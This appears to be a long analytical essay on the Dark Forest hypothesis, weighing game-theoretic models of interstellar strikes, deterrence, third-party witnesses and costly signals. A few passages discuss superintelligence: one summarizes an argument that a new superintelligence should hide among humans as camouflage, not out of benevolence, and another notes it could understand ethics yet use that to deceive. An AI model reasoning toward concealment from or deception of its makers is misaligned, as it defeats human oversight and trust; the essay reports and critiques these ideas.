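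Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that higher scorers don't trust a less able partner to see the benefit of cooperating. If they are right, these players resemble the level 1 civilizations in Kuusela and Roy's simulation, which attacked because they expected their neighbour to behave erratically. The experiment was small, and defecting in a game for a few cents is very different from destroying a planet. But it is relevant to the encounter that looks most dangerous in Ou's simulation, between a powerful civilization and a much weaker one. If the stronger side also thinks the weaker one reasons poorly, it has another reason not to trust it.

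## What could greater intelligence reveal that would favour restraint?

The case against Liu is that a more intelligent civilization may learn facts that favour restraint. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Greater intelligence improves a civilization's picture of its surroundings as well as its planning.
2. Whether a civilization does better to strike or to hold back depends partly on facts about those surroundings.
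3. Some of these facts may favour restraint.
4. An advanced civilization could learn them.
5. So advanced intelligence need not lead civilizations to fear and attack one another.

The relevant facts are structural features of the cosmic environment, meaning they hold whatever a civilization values and affect which choice serves it best. The speed of light is one, but a fondness for other species isn't, because it would influence only the civilizations that had it.

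Liu claims that every rational civilization concludes it should strike. One plausible environment in which a well-informed civilization does better to hold back is enough to refute this, and so to show that advanced civilizations need not attack. To show the much stronger claim that they will not attack, someone would have to establish that our universe is such an environment and that civilizations discover this in time, which nobody has done.

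Something like this happened during the Cold War. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, recounts that in 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to bring on a war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. The reasoning resembled Liu's. If war has some chance of breaking out every year, it will probably come eventually, and a later war would be worse. Talk of preventive war largely ended once both sides had submarines that could survive a first strike, and once people realized that fallout and nuclear winter could doom the attacker too. Neither government had to become kinder. (Moral objections also played a part, and a nuclear winter on one planet obviously can't harm another.)

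### How one fact can reverse the choice

In the *Dark Forest Theory* model, much can depend on a single fact. In one case, two civilizations have found each other and the base threat is one in ten. If one believes that strikes succeed seven times in ten and can't tell what the other will do, striking is much the safer choice, so it prepares to strike.

Before launching, the civilization studies the problem further and finds that strikes succeed only four times in ten. That makes waiting slightly safer than striking, so it holds back, even though its goals and its ability to calculate haven't changed. Peace also becomes more stable, now breaking down only once 56 percent of non-hostile civilizations would strike, instead of 22 percent.

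But the research might have shown that strikes succeed 95% of the time. Striking would then be safer even if every non-hostile neighbour were certain to wait. Two civilizations that trusted each other when they believed the figure was 70% would each have reason to attack once they learned the true one.

Several structural features could affect the choice:

| Structural feature | Assumption it alters | Favours restraint if | Favours striking if |
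|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of attack and defence | Strikes usually succeed | Defenders can stop or dodge most attacks | Attacks arrive without warning and rarely miss |
| Spread over many systems | One strike removes the danger | Survivors elsewhere can strike back | The attacker can find and hit every settlement |
| Unclaimed resources | Growth brings civilizations into conflict | Empty systems are easier to take than inhabited ones | Every useful system has an owner |
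| Limits on technology | A weak neighbour can suddenly become deadly | Growth is slow or predictable | Growth comes in large, unpredictable leaps |

### Attack and defence in space

Korhonen separates a successful attack into identifying all the essential targets, hitting them hard enough, and permanently destroying the victim's ability to retaliate. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives roughly what Ou calls the chance of a successful strike. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of success at each step succeeds about 73 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent overall, it needs a chance of more than 98 percent at each step, and with only 74 percent at each step, its overall chance is about 40 percent.

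Korhonen includes a fourth probability in the multiplication, that no other civilization responds. Even if each of the four is 95 percent, the attacker has an 18.5 percent chance of being attacked in return, and at 90 percent the chance is 34 percent. He thinks this should make attackers cautious, since nuclear strategists have considered the threat of losing a tenth of a country, or even a hundredth, enough to deter. The comparison leaves out the danger of doing nothing. Accepting an 18.5 percent risk to remove a neighbour makes sense if it would otherwise almost certainly attack, but not if it is harmless.

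Planets are easy to hit and hard to protect. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne object moving at three-quarters of the speed of light carries as much energy as 11 billion tonnes of TNT, compared with an estimated 6.5 billion tonnes for all the nuclear weapons on Earth. He calculates that a telescope as good as Hubble might notice a large probe coming at 12 percent of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

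Civilizations that have left their planets may be far safer. Wiblin's *War in space* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy. The galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, about as far as the Milky Way is from Andromeda. Laser beams would give no warning, but the attacker would see its targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and its beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could still hit stars and planets, whose motion is predictable, but it would have little chance of hitting billions of small habitats that kept changing course at random.

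Projectiles could steer towards such habitats as they approached. Light from the launch would arrive first, however, and if the projectiles travelled at 90 percent of light speed, a defender that spotted it would have about a quarter of a million years to prepare. A small push far from the target would make the projectiles miss, so the defender wouldn't need to destroy them. Invasion ships would have to brake on arrival, which would reveal them to a defender with all its industry close at hand. Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage.

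An anonymous physics critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes several of these steps but accepts that the conclusion is probably right. One objection is that laser beams spread out, which makes them less precise. Over that distance, infrared light from an emitter 1,000 kilometres wide would cover a patch some 60 million kilometres across. Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of the beam, but if the beam carried as much power as Wiblin supposes, that would still be enough to break the planet apart within hours.

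According to the critique, deflecting a million-tonne projectile at short range would take about 10²⁰ joules, so a slight push would not be enough. But accelerating the projectile to 90 percent of light speed takes about a million times as much energy, so the defender still has the advantage. A more serious objection is that Millidge's analysis assumes two equally capable sides, when unequal ones are more likely. Calling the result circular, as the critique does, goes too far, because the analysis could have found that attack has the advantage between equals. Still, we can learn little from it about what happens when an old civilization finds a young one.

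Wiblin says the defender's advantage grows as the galaxies get farther apart, so it should be much smaller between neighbouring stars. An attacker ten light-years away has to predict where a habitat will be after only 20 years, not five million. Liu's civilizations are separated by interstellar distances, as humanity would probably be from the first civilization it meets.

### Civilizations spread over many systems

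Liu's hunter removes a danger with one shot, but if the target lives around many stars, every settlement that survives can retaliate. Suppose a weapon destroys the settlements in one star system 95 percent of the time, independently of the outcome in other systems. The chance of destroying a civilization spread over ten systems is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 16 systems it falls to 44 percent, just below the level at which striking is risk-dominant when the base threat is one in ten.

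Assuming independence is generous, because an attacker that understood its target well enough to hit one colony could probably hit others. But an attacker that didn't know a colony existed would fail however good its weapons were, and Korhonen emphasizes this problem. If a million civilizations were scattered evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. With 100,000 civilizations, the delay would be almost 900 years. He expects humanity to have a permanent foothold in space within 100 to 200 years, so an attack based on such old information would probably leave survivors.

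Even a few survivors could matter, because at a growth rate of 1 percent a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen says a little over 700 years, but that requires 2 percent growth. An attacker could leave machines in the system to hunt survivors, though he notes that this would take more resources and add more ways to fail.

A ship that can carry colonists between stars can also destroy a planet. Korhonen warns that a neighbour may see the ability to make such trips as a threat in itself. A civilization might therefore be in the most danger just as it begins to spread, when it looks threatening but one attack could still destroy it.

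### Unclaimed resources

Liu's second axiom implies that growing civilizations will eventually want the same matter. Korhonen, like Lane, doubts that advanced civilizations would fight over it, because a civilization that can cross interstellar space must have learned to recycle nearly everything aboard its ships and could do the same at home. Even in an inhabited system, such a civilization may find the asteroids and giant planets more useful than the inhabited planet.

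This reason for restraint applies even to a civilization with no concern for others. In Wiblin's example, a machine whose only goal was to make paper clips would make more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading another. The exception is an attacker that would accept any loss to destroy its neighbour for ideological reasons.

However, abundance may not last. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, points out that even slow population growth can fill the Galaxy within a few million years. A population that grew by a thousandth of a percent a year would multiply by about 22,000 in the first million years, and by more than a billion trillion in five million if nothing stopped it. Civilizations would have to limit their growth or eventually run out of empty systems. Even in a full Galaxy, conquest would not be worthwhile if defenders could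 make attackers lose more than they gained.

Plentiful resources also do little to reduce fear, because a civilization that strikes to avoid being killed isn't doing it for resources. Abundance can help indirectly if it leaves fewer civilizations with a motive to be hostile. For example, cutting the base threat from 0.10 to 0.03 would make mutual restraint an equilibrium even with weapons that work 95 percent of the time. Striking would still be the safer choice for a civilization that couldn't tell what its neighbour would do.

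### Limits on technological growth

Liu's technological explosion is less of a danger if growth is predictable. *Dark Forest Theory* sets a limit on γ, the chance that a peaceful neighbour becomes a deadly threat before anyone can check. Let c be the gap between the capability the neighbour is expected to reach in that time and the capability that would make it deadly, and let σ measure the uncertainty of its growth, with both on a logarithmic scale. Then

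γ ≤ σ²/c².

Suppose the neighbour is expected to remain ten times too weak, so that c is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. If σ is 0.5, meaning its growth typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about 1.6, then γ is at most 0.047. If there is also a one in ten chance that the neighbour is already hostile, the base threat is at most 0.14. Peace is possible because this is well below 0.30, the threshold for weapons that work seven times in ten.

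Being able to predict a neighbour's growth is not reassuring if the neighbour is expected to catch up. An old civilization that had reached the limits of technology might be confident that a young one would get there too, and slow, steady growth would only help it predict when. Its decision would then depend on how well two mature civilizations could defend themselves from each other. It can safely let the young one grow up if Wiblin is right that prepared defenders nearly always survive, but it has a strong reason to attack early if mature weapons nearly always succeed.

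### Published versions of the argument

Chenliang Zhao (2025) argues more broadly in *Civilization Causality Theory* that the Dark Forest hypothesis is structurally unstable because it projects the fears of "embodied" civilizations, whose members can die and run short of resources, onto more advanced ones. In Zhao's account, embodied civilizations tend to turn inward, towards virtual worlds, because exploring exposes them to danger. The advanced ones, which Zhao calls agent civilizations, exist to continue a function or mission. They have little strategic use for more resources, and gain nothing by destroying a civilization whose aims they can't interpret and whose destruction they can't be sure of. A companion essay, *The Fermi Paradox Is Not a Paradox*, adds that expansion brings irreversible risks without a guaranteed benefit.

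Part of this argument is structural, since an attack with an uncertain outcome is a bad risk for any civilization. Much of the rest describes what Zhao expects advanced civilizations to want, with no model or evidence to support it. An agent civilization would presumably still object to being destroyed, because that would end its mission. Liu's chain of suspicion also starts from the difficulty of interpreting another civilization's intentions, so that difficulty can't count in favour of peace without an explanation of why it would be reassuring.

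Dhillon (2025), in *A Silent Universe and the Future of AGI*, takes the Dark Forest seriously as a precaution and argues that a newly built superintelligence in one should hide among its makers. If it broke away from humanity and expanded quickly, older civilizations might notice a rival and destroy it, whereas growth that looked like ordinary human progress would attract less attention. The superintelligence would then have a reason to keep humanity flourishing as camouflage, which Dhillon says has nothing to do with benevolence.

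In a dark forest, fear of alien civilizations could make a superintelligence gentler towards humans and other weaker beings around it. This doesn't suggest that it would spare those civilizations. The argument's weak point is its assumption that they could tell a fast-growing machine from a fast-growing human economy at a distance, and would care about the difference.

The most optimistic case comes from *Alien Axiology*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI. It argues that more intelligent species cooperate more, even with other species, and that there will always be someone smarter. A civilization that dominates weaker ones has no grounds to object when a stronger one does the same to it. The essay therefore concludes that the equilibrium is not to abuse power, "lest you invite others to do the same back to you."

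The word "invite" assumes that how a civilization treats a weak neighbour affects how a stronger one, arriving later, will treat it. Unless that is true, sparing the neighbour protects nobody. It might be true if the stronger civilization had been watching or reasons the same way, but the essay doesn't argue for either. The essay also considers the possibility that some aliens are too stupid to see the point of cooperation, and replies that they couldn't keep beating cleverer opponents, any more than a weak chess player could keep beating a strong one. But with a good enough weapon, they could destroy a cleverer opponent in a single first strike and wouldn't need to win repeatedly.

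Another argument for restraint is that a superintelligence might be watched. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* argues that it can't know whether it is in a simulation or whether aliens are observing it, and that sparing life on Earth would take up very little of what it could eventually own, so it does better to spare us. If Earth's system were one hundred-billionth of its future resources, and observers would take everything from a mind that exterminated us, even a one in ten billion chance of such observers would be enough reason to spare us.

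A bolder version of the argument is that expansion itself is dangerous. A civilization that spread quickly might alarm an older one, or prompt whoever runs the simulation to end it, and because light takes time to travel, it could never rule this out. Caution here would be a much greater sacrifice, since the civilization would give up most of what it could have. The argument also needs a reason to think that observers punish expansion more often than they punish timidity, because a simulator could reward either. It is also harder to apply to a dangerous neighbour than to harmless life, since sparing the neighbour could mean extinction. *What can we say about the cosmic host* raises a similar doubt about Bostrom's idea that advanced civilizations' preferences might set norms for the rest. The idea relies on assumptions about alien motives and shared ways of thinking that need better grounding.

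### Does intelligence bring good values?

Some people believe that sufficient intelligence is a kind of "superwisdom". On this view, telling better from worse is part of thinking well, so a mind that could see the elegance of an equation would also see the value of living things and want to preserve them. *Alien Axiology* leans toward this view, calling it "abject hand-waving" to imagine aliens who surpass us in everything except ethics.

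The usual objection is that recognizing a quality is different from caring about it. A physicist may favour elegant equations because they tend to work, and a superintelligence might do the same without wanting to protect elegant animals. If the orthogonality thesis is correct, a superintelligence could understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding to deceive us.

The structural argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. It could persuade even a machine whose only goal was to have more paper clips, because a failed attack or a ruinous war would leave it with fewer of them, whereas an appeal to the beauty of other civilizations would give that machine no reason for restraint.

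### When the facts favour attack

The facts may not favour peace. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* considers a civilization that lives aboard a vessel travelling so close to the speed of light that a year in the Galaxy lasts less than an hour on board. A planet could go through a century of technical progress in what felt to the travellers like four days, which makes the threat from Liu's technological explosion worse. The paper concludes that a civilization whose enemies could rise this quickly has a strong motive to hide, or to send out probes that destroy potential rivals first.

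Such cases refute the claim that greater intelligence will not lead civilizations to attack one another, but not the weaker claim that it need not. If nearly every strike in our universe succeeded, Liu would still be wrong that reason alone demands killing, but young civilizations would be in just as much danger as he says.

### Learning the facts too late

A civilization may also have to decide whether to strike before it knows which kind of universe it lives in, and complete ignorance doesn't favour restraint. Suppose that in Ou's model it considers every success rate for a strike from 0 to 1 equally likely, with the base threat at one in ten and even odds that a non-hostile neighbour strikes. Its average risk of death is then about 17 percent if it strikes and 27.5 percent if it waits. If chance decides whose weapon lands first when both strike, the risk from striking rises to about 26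 percent, nearly the same as from waiting.

A civilization can learn some of the missing facts from home. It can work out how beams spread and how much energy a projectile needs, test defences against its own weapons, and count empty star systems with telescopes. But it can't learn from home whether a particular neighbour has hidden colonies. Korhonen argues that reliable estimates would require experience of fighting other civilizations, which few are likely to have had and survived.

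A civilization can also look weaker than it is. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern resort and decides that they pose no threat to his war galleon. An advanced civilization might build a primitive-looking decoy to lure attackers into revealing themselves. A potential attacker should therefore put less trust in signs that a neighbour is weak, which favours restraint as long as the attacker has something to lose.

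A civilization also gives up less by waiting to learn more when signals and weapons take centuries to arrive. If an attack would already arrive 400 years after the events that prompted it, another 50 years of observation adds only an eighth to the delay. But the neighbour keeps growing during those 50 years. Waiting makes sense when the expected value of the information exceeds the added danger, and a civilization that feared a sudden leap in its neighbour's abilities might decide that the danger was greater.

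Young civilizations have the most to fear, and they have had the least time to learn. Korhonen thinks the most threatening kind may be one that can send weapons to another star but still lives around only one, because a single attack could wipe it out. But even that civilization has some reason to wait. The median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than ours, so most civilizations it found would probably be far ahead of it, and attacking them would be nearly suicidal.

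Some frightened newcomers might attack anyway, and each one adds to the base threat that all other civilizations face, including older ones. Older civilizations can remain restrained under a base threat of up to 60 percent if strikes succeed 40 percent of the time, but only up to 30 percent if strikes succeed 70 percent of the time.

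## How do undetected third parties change the decision to strike?

A civilization that destroys its neighbour removes one danger and may create another, because civilizations it has never found may see the attack. If it stayed quiet, they would have little to notice. Destroying a planet releases an enormous amount of energy, and anyone with a good telescope pointed the right way could see the impact, the launch or both. The launch reveals where the attacker lives, while the impact alone reveals only that an attacker exists. The victim may also work out where the weapon came from and have time to tell someone.

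### Witnesses

Korhonen argues that civilizations that witness an attack would have good reason to strike the attacker. A civilization that has exterminated one neighbour without provocation may do it again. It has also shown what its weapons can do, so a witness that strikes it would face a different kind of risk than a civilization that attacks a stranger it knows nothing about.

He expects most witnesses to be relatives. If intelligent species are rare, other civilizations close enough to matter will usually be offshoots of the victim's species or the attacker's own. Offshoots probably keep in touch and could warn each other. The attacker's own colonies may be its worst enemies. They need the same kinds of planets as the homeworld, so they have reason to fear it if it is willing to exterminate rivals. Anyone who retaliates also may not distinguish the colonies from the homeworld.

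Witnesses also make short distances less favourable to an attacker. When civilizations are far apart, the target has centuries to spread and arm itself before a weapon arrives. Shorter distances reduce that delay, but more civilizations are then close enough to see the weapon. This matters less if the attacker can disguise its launches, and distance also delays retaliation. A witness 100 light-years away learns of the strike a century later, and its own weapon needs at least another century to arrive, so the attacker has at least 200 years to fortify itself or move.

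In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou proves that each additional civilization that might see a strike lowers the attacker's payoff. Even a small risk from witnesses can change the decision. In the earlier example where weapons work 95 percent of the time, striking carries a 4.75 percent chance of death, and waiting among otherwise peaceful neighbours carries a 9.5 percent chance. If witnesses add a separate 5 percent risk to striking, the two chances of death are about equal, and peace becomes possible again. If weapons work 70 percent of the time, the added risk has to be about 22 percent before restraint is risk-dominant.

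Suppose that each unseen civilization has a one in ten chance of noticing the strike, and that one in ten of them attacks whatever it finds, whether or not it cares about the victim. The striker's risk of being attacked is then 5 percent in the first case, with six unseen civilizations, and 22 percent in the second, with 36.

### Does one neighbour imply many?

Jebari and Asker infer that if we have one nearby neighbour, there are many other civilizations we haven't seen. Because we have survived among them, they also infer that something prevents attacks. Whatever restrains the others probably restrains our neighbour too, so if both sides reason this way, neither falls into the Hobbesian trap.

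If civilizations arise independently, we can reasonably infer from one nearby civilization that there are many others. If the Galaxy is a disc 100,000 light-years across and 1,000 thick, with a million civilizations at random positions, the chance that at least one is within 100 light-years of us is about 41 percent. With a thousand civilizations, it is about one in 1,900. Finding a neighbour that close would therefore favour a million over a thousand by almost 800 to one. But if life spread from one star to the next, or the neighbour is a colony, civilizations come in clusters, and finding one is much weaker evidence about the rest of the Galaxy.

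The inference that a protective mechanism explains our survival is weaker. Only surviving civilizations can ask why nobody has attacked them, however dangerous the Galaxy is. Earth has also produced radio signals for only about a century, so an attacker waiting for them more than about 50 light-years away could not have hit us yet, even with weapons that travel at almost the speed of light. Our survival is still evidence against some kinds of attacker. Korhonen points out that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place automated weapons around most stars, and that it would be foolish to hold them back until its victims had developed technology.

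The last step is from a mechanism that protects civilizations in general to one that protects two that have just met. Jebari and Asker leave the mechanism open, and the conclusion depends on what it is:

| Why most civilizations have not been attacked | Does it still protect two that have found each other? |
|---|---|
| Strikes usually fail | Yes |
| Witnesses punish attackers | Yes, if they can see the strike |
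| Few civilizations want to attack | Mostly, unless fear makes the others strike |
| Civilizations are hard to find | No |
| Attackers wait for signs of technology | No |

The neighbour's own history would help tell these apart. If it had been conspicuous for a million years, something other than hiding must have kept it alive, and Jebari and Asker's argument would be strong. If it had been hiding until we found it, its survival would be what Liu predicts.

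### The open roster

Korhonen expects unseen civilizations to punish attackers, and Jebari and Asker expect something to restrain them. Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, asks what a civilization can conclude if it assumes neither. His model applies to any agent (anything that makes decisions) that has located another agent nearby. The model has an open roster, which means no agent can know that its list of the others is complete. A thorough search can make it extremely unlikely that the agent has missed someone nearby, but can't rule it out.

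The agent can strike the other agent it has located, collaborate with it, or do neither, and it keeps to the course it chooses. Its only aim is to survive as long as possible. Time runs in steps, and Dam measures each course by the expected number of steps the agent survives to begin.

His first result is that the agent can never know its favoured course is best, however much it knows about its neighbour, unless it has observed that every other course would destroy it. Otherwise, some possible arrangement of unseen agents is consistent with everything it has observed and makes another course better.

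The second result is about probability. An unseen agent "acts" if it attacks the deciding agent, helps it, or strikes the neighbour. Suppose that one course is better than another when no unseen agent acts. It remains better, whatever else the agent believes, as long as

w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | Probability that an unseen agent acts |
| m | How many more expected steps the favoured course gives if no unseen agent acts |
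| a | Chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks |
| n | Number of steps after the first (at least two) |

The formula comes from comparing the favoured course at its worst with the alternative at its best. In Dam's model nobody attacks the agent in the first step, and an attack in the next one takes effect only afterwards. Even at its worst, then, the favoured course gives slightly more than 1 + a steps. The alternative does best if an unseen agent removes the neighbour at once and then keeps the deciding agent alive almost indefinitely. The agent then has a chance of nearly a of being there at each of the remaining n − 1 steps, so the alternative gives almost a(n − 1) more. If this worst case has probability w, the favoured course has an expected advantage of

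(1 − w)m − wa(n − 1),

and this stops being positive at the threshold. The threshold is always below one half, because without unseen agents no course can beat another by as much as a(n − 1).

### A known aggressor

Dam considers a case that looks as favourable to striking as possible. The neighbour is certain to attack in every step after the first, and each attack succeeds 99 percent of the time. The agent's strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, and the agent has a 90 percent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks.

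Over two later steps, an agent that does neither can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 1.91 steps. An agent that strikes will probably destroy the aggressor before the first attack, and it can expect 2.63 steps. The difference, m, is 0.722. Since a(n − 1) is 0.9, the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

The worst case for striking is one where an unseen agent destroys the aggressor before it can attack. That agent then protects the deciding agent if it has held back, and attacks it if it has struck:

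| Course | No unseen agent acts | Worst case for striking |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2.63 | Just over 1.90 |
| Do neither | 1.91 | Just under 2.80 |

Even against an agent that is certain to attack, striking is better whatever the unseen agents would do only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 0.445. Above that figure, whether striking is better depends on beliefs about what they would do. If they would do the same thing whether or not the deciding agent struck, and would never help it, striking this aggressor would remain better however likely they were to act.

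An agent with an opinion about unseen agents can therefore draw a more definite conclusion than the theorem alone allows. If they are as likely to reward restraint and punish striking as to do the reverse, the two possibilities cancel out and striking the aggressor is still better. If there is an 80 percent chance that they act in one of these two ways, restraint is better only if punishing striking accounts for more than about 60 percent of that chance. Korhonen gives a reason to expect unseen agents to lean towards punishing strikes, since an unprovoked killer looks dangerous to everyone. But this neighbour is an aggressor, and a witness who knew that might see the strike as self-defence.

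Dam does not recommend any course of action. The bound of one half applies to attacking, collaborating, and doing neither, so it weakens confident arguments for restraint as much as confident arguments for attack. Someone who would leave a neighbour alone because it is harmless ignores unseen agents, as does someone who would destroy it because it is dangerous. An unseen hostile agent might attack civilizations that look passive, or use a friendly exchange of signals to locate and attack both civilizations.

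### How much depends on unseen helpers

The threshold for striking the known aggressor falls as the agent looks further ahead, to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. At 0.039, a 4 percent chance that an unseen agent acts would be enough to undermine the case for striking.

Almost all of this fall comes from the possibility of help. Over two hundred steps, striking the aggressor gains the agent about 7.3 expected steps, because it will probably die of something else before long. A sufficiently powerful helper could keep it alive for nearly all two hundred. The longer the horizon, the more the agent stands to lose by driving such a helper away. Dam also calculates the thresholds on the assumption that no unseen agent helps:

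| Comparison | Later steps | Help is possible | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking a known aggressor, against doing neither | 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| The same | 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| The same | 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |
| Collaborating with a reliable partner, against doing neither | 60 | 0.459 | 0.85 |

The model allows for third parties that help a stranger, but it doesn't specify who they would be or why they would help. The lowest thresholds require help that makes survival nearly certain in every step. If help could raise the agent's chance of surviving a step only from 90 to 95 percent, the threshold over two hundred steps would be about 0.30 instead of 0.039. A civilization that thought such help very unlikely could reasonably ignore the lowest thresholds, but the bound of one half on striking would remain.

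Collaboration is different. In the last row of the table, the partner returns every favour, and its help makes survival certain in each later step unless somebody else attacks. If no unseen agent would help, the threshold for collaborating is only 0.10 when there are two later steps, but it climbs to 0.59 with twenty steps and 0.85 with sixty, and approaches one over longer periods. It rises because the benefits of a partnership keep growing, whereas the possible gain from doing neither is limited. This advantage requires complete knowledge of the partner, which Liu's chain of suspicion rules out.

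Distance also matters, because unseen agents can't respond to a strike until they learn of it. When help is possible and there are six later steps, the threshold for striking the aggressor is 0.398 if a response can arrive in the first of those steps, 0.525 if none can arrive before the third, and 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. An agent that was sure it had found everyone nearby could therefore strike with more confidence, but no agent in Dam's model can be sure of this.

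### Displacement

Dam constructs a case in which being seen saves an attacker's life, an effect he calls displacement.

The deciding agent's neighbour is harmless, but two unseen agents, one strong and one weak, are hostile. Each can attack once. The strong one already knows where the deciding agent is, and its attack would succeed 99 percent of the time. The weak one doesn't know yet, and its attack would succeed only 10 percent of the time.

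If the agent does neither, the strong attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding it still there, so an attack is worth 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.891. The attacker attacks because a target elsewhere is worth only 0.847. If the agent strikes its neighbour, the flash reveals the agent to the weak attacker, which reaches it first and has about a one in ten chance of destroying it. The strong attacker is then less likely to find the agent still there, which lowers the value of its attack to 0.803, so it goes elsewhere.

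The agent can expect to survive for 1.97 of seven steps if it neither strikes nor collaborates, and for 4.87 if it strikes, which is close to the 5.22 it could expect if nobody attacked it. The strike worked by attracting a weak enemy that got in the way of a strong one, not by frightening anyone or removing a threat. Dam compares this to predators that interfere with each other's hunting. Collaborating can have the same effect if it reveals the agent to the weak attacker.

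Displacement is no reason to attack a harmless neighbour. In this example it works only if the strong attacker's other target is worth between 0.803 and 0.891, and the agent would have to know about enemies it hasn't seen. But the example does show that an attacker isn't always worse off when others can see it.

### Who bears the cost of striking?

An attacker takes the whole risk of exposure, while everyone who feared the victim benefits. This is what produces the volunteer's dilemma that Navarro and Pereau describe, where c is the loss from attacking and v the gain from the planet's destruction. In the usual solution to such a game, each of the N civilizations attacks with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between attacking and leaving it to someone else. This happens when the chance that nobody else attacks is c/v, so each attacks with probability

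1 − (c/v)^(1/(N − 1)).

If c is a tenth of v, each civilization attacks with probability 0.90 when there are two, 0.23 when there are ten and 0.023 when there are a hundred. The chance that at least one attacks falls much less, from 99 percent to 92 and then 90 percent. Navarro and Pereau conclude that "a world-killer will always emerge", but their formula gives the planet a chance of about c/v of escaping attack when there are many civilizations.

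Their attack is anonymous, so c includes no punishment by witnesses. If witnesses would punish the attacker, having more of them also raises c. The planet's chance of survival then grows with the number of civilizations watching, and nobody attacks once c exceeds v.

However, punishment raises the same difficulty, because a witness that destroys the attacker also reveals itself. Each witness would therefore rather leave the job to another. If a witness that punishes the attacker gives up a third of what it gains from the attacker's removal, the attacker has about a one in three chance of escaping, even when a great many witnesses want it gone. Korhonen's argument is therefore strongest when one witness is powerful enough to punish without much risk.

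Witnesses might also become more dangerous to everyone. Kwan Hong Tan, who reconstructed the Dark Forest as a two-player Bayesian game, published an agent-based model, *When does a Dark Forest emerge?*, later in September 2026. It simulates many individual decision-makers to show the combined effect of their choices. As Dam describes it, civilizations enter and leave a galaxy of limited size, and nearby observers become more hostile after seeing an attack. Tan finds that a dark forest develops only under some conditions, and calls it a "phase rather than a universal equilibrium".

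In Tan's model, observers grow more hostile by rule rather than through their own reasoning. Attackers also consider only retaliation from the target, not how observers will react. A civilization that anticipated that reaction would have another reason to hold back, so the model may overstate how often good reasoners would attack.

### Deterrence by threatened exposure

A civilization can also deter an invader by threatening to reveal the invader's position to undetected third parties that would destroy it, as Luo Ji does to stop the Trisolaran invasion. The blog post *Bookish #1* explains that broadcasting the position of Trisolaris would doom Earth as well, because a third party that found either planet could discover their record of communication and identify the other. Navarro and Pereau model the standoff as a deterrence game in which revealing both positions would "inevitably lead to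 the annihilation of both planets".

This kind of deterrence matters because it could protect a young civilization that can't hit back, and Liu's argument is most convincing against such a target. A young civilization may have a transmitter long before it has an interstellar weapon. In the earlier example, the stronger side should attack if it sees more than about a one in 7,000 chance that its neighbour will one day attack it. If there is a 1 percent chance that the victim's broadcast will lead to the attacker's destruction, that threshold rises to about one in 70.

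The threat works only if the attacker believes it. Let d be the chance that the victim broadcasts, G the attacker's gain from a successful attack and L its loss if the broadcast brings destruction. Attacking is worthwhile if (1 − d)G is greater than dL. If Luo Ji has a 90 percent chance of broadcasting, the Trisolarans should attack only if the loss is less than a ninth of the gain. If Cheng Xin has a 10 percent chance, they should attack if the loss is less than nine times the gain. For a civilization that puts survival first, the loss from extinction should be far more than nine times the gain, so even Cheng Xin ought to have deterred them. Their attack makes sense only because staying at home is dangerous too. In the novels, their planet orbits among three suns that will eventually destroy it.

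A victim that is about to die has nothing more to lose by broadcasting, which makes its threat easier to believe. An attacker could weaken the threat by promising to spare some of the victims, who would then have a reason to stay silent. Weapons that move at nearly the speed of light might also arrive before the victims could broadcast, so the transmitter would have to be somewhere the attacker couldn't find it, and set to broadcast automatically if its owners fell silent.

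The threat also depends on hostile civilizations responding to the broadcast. If the unseen civilizations are peaceful or only hiding, the threat is empty, so this kind of deterrence works best in the universe Liu describes. Even there, the punishment may be slow. Dam notes that destruction is immediate in Navarro and Pereau's games. If the nearest hostile civilization is 500 light-years away, its weapon can't arrive until about a thousand years after the broadcast. An attacker that could settle other stars in that time might accept the loss of its home planet.

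## Can civilizations cooperate when they cannot trust or quickly answer each other?

Korhonen expects the threat of retaliation to deter attacks even if civilizations can never convey peaceful intentions. But deterrence leaves both sides afraid. To feel safe, a civilization needs another reason to expect restraint from its neighbour. It might see the neighbour do something that a hostile civilization would avoid, build up a long record of dealings with it, or conclude that a mind like its own will make the same choice.

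### Signals that a hostile civilization would not send

A friendly message is uninformative if a hostile civilization would send it too. Economists study actions that are more convincing because they are difficult or expensive. In Michael Spence's model, a degree can show that a job applicant is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, because less capable people would find the degree too hard to get.

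*Dark Forest Theory* gives the condition for a signal to separate peaceful civilizations from hostile ones. If V is what the sender gains from being trusted, then

cost to a peaceful sender ≤ V ≤ cost to a hostile sender.

Suppose V, the value of being trusted, is 10. If a peaceful civilization would lose 4 by disarming and a hostile one would lose 15, only the peaceful one will disarm. If either kind would lose 6 by sending a gift, both will send it and the receiver learns nothing. If either would lose 12, neither will send it. To show that a sender is peaceful, a signal must therefore impose a greater loss on hostile senders than on peaceful ones. Hostile civilizations may also value trust more, since they can exploit a neighbour that lowers its guard, and then the loss needed to deter them is even larger.

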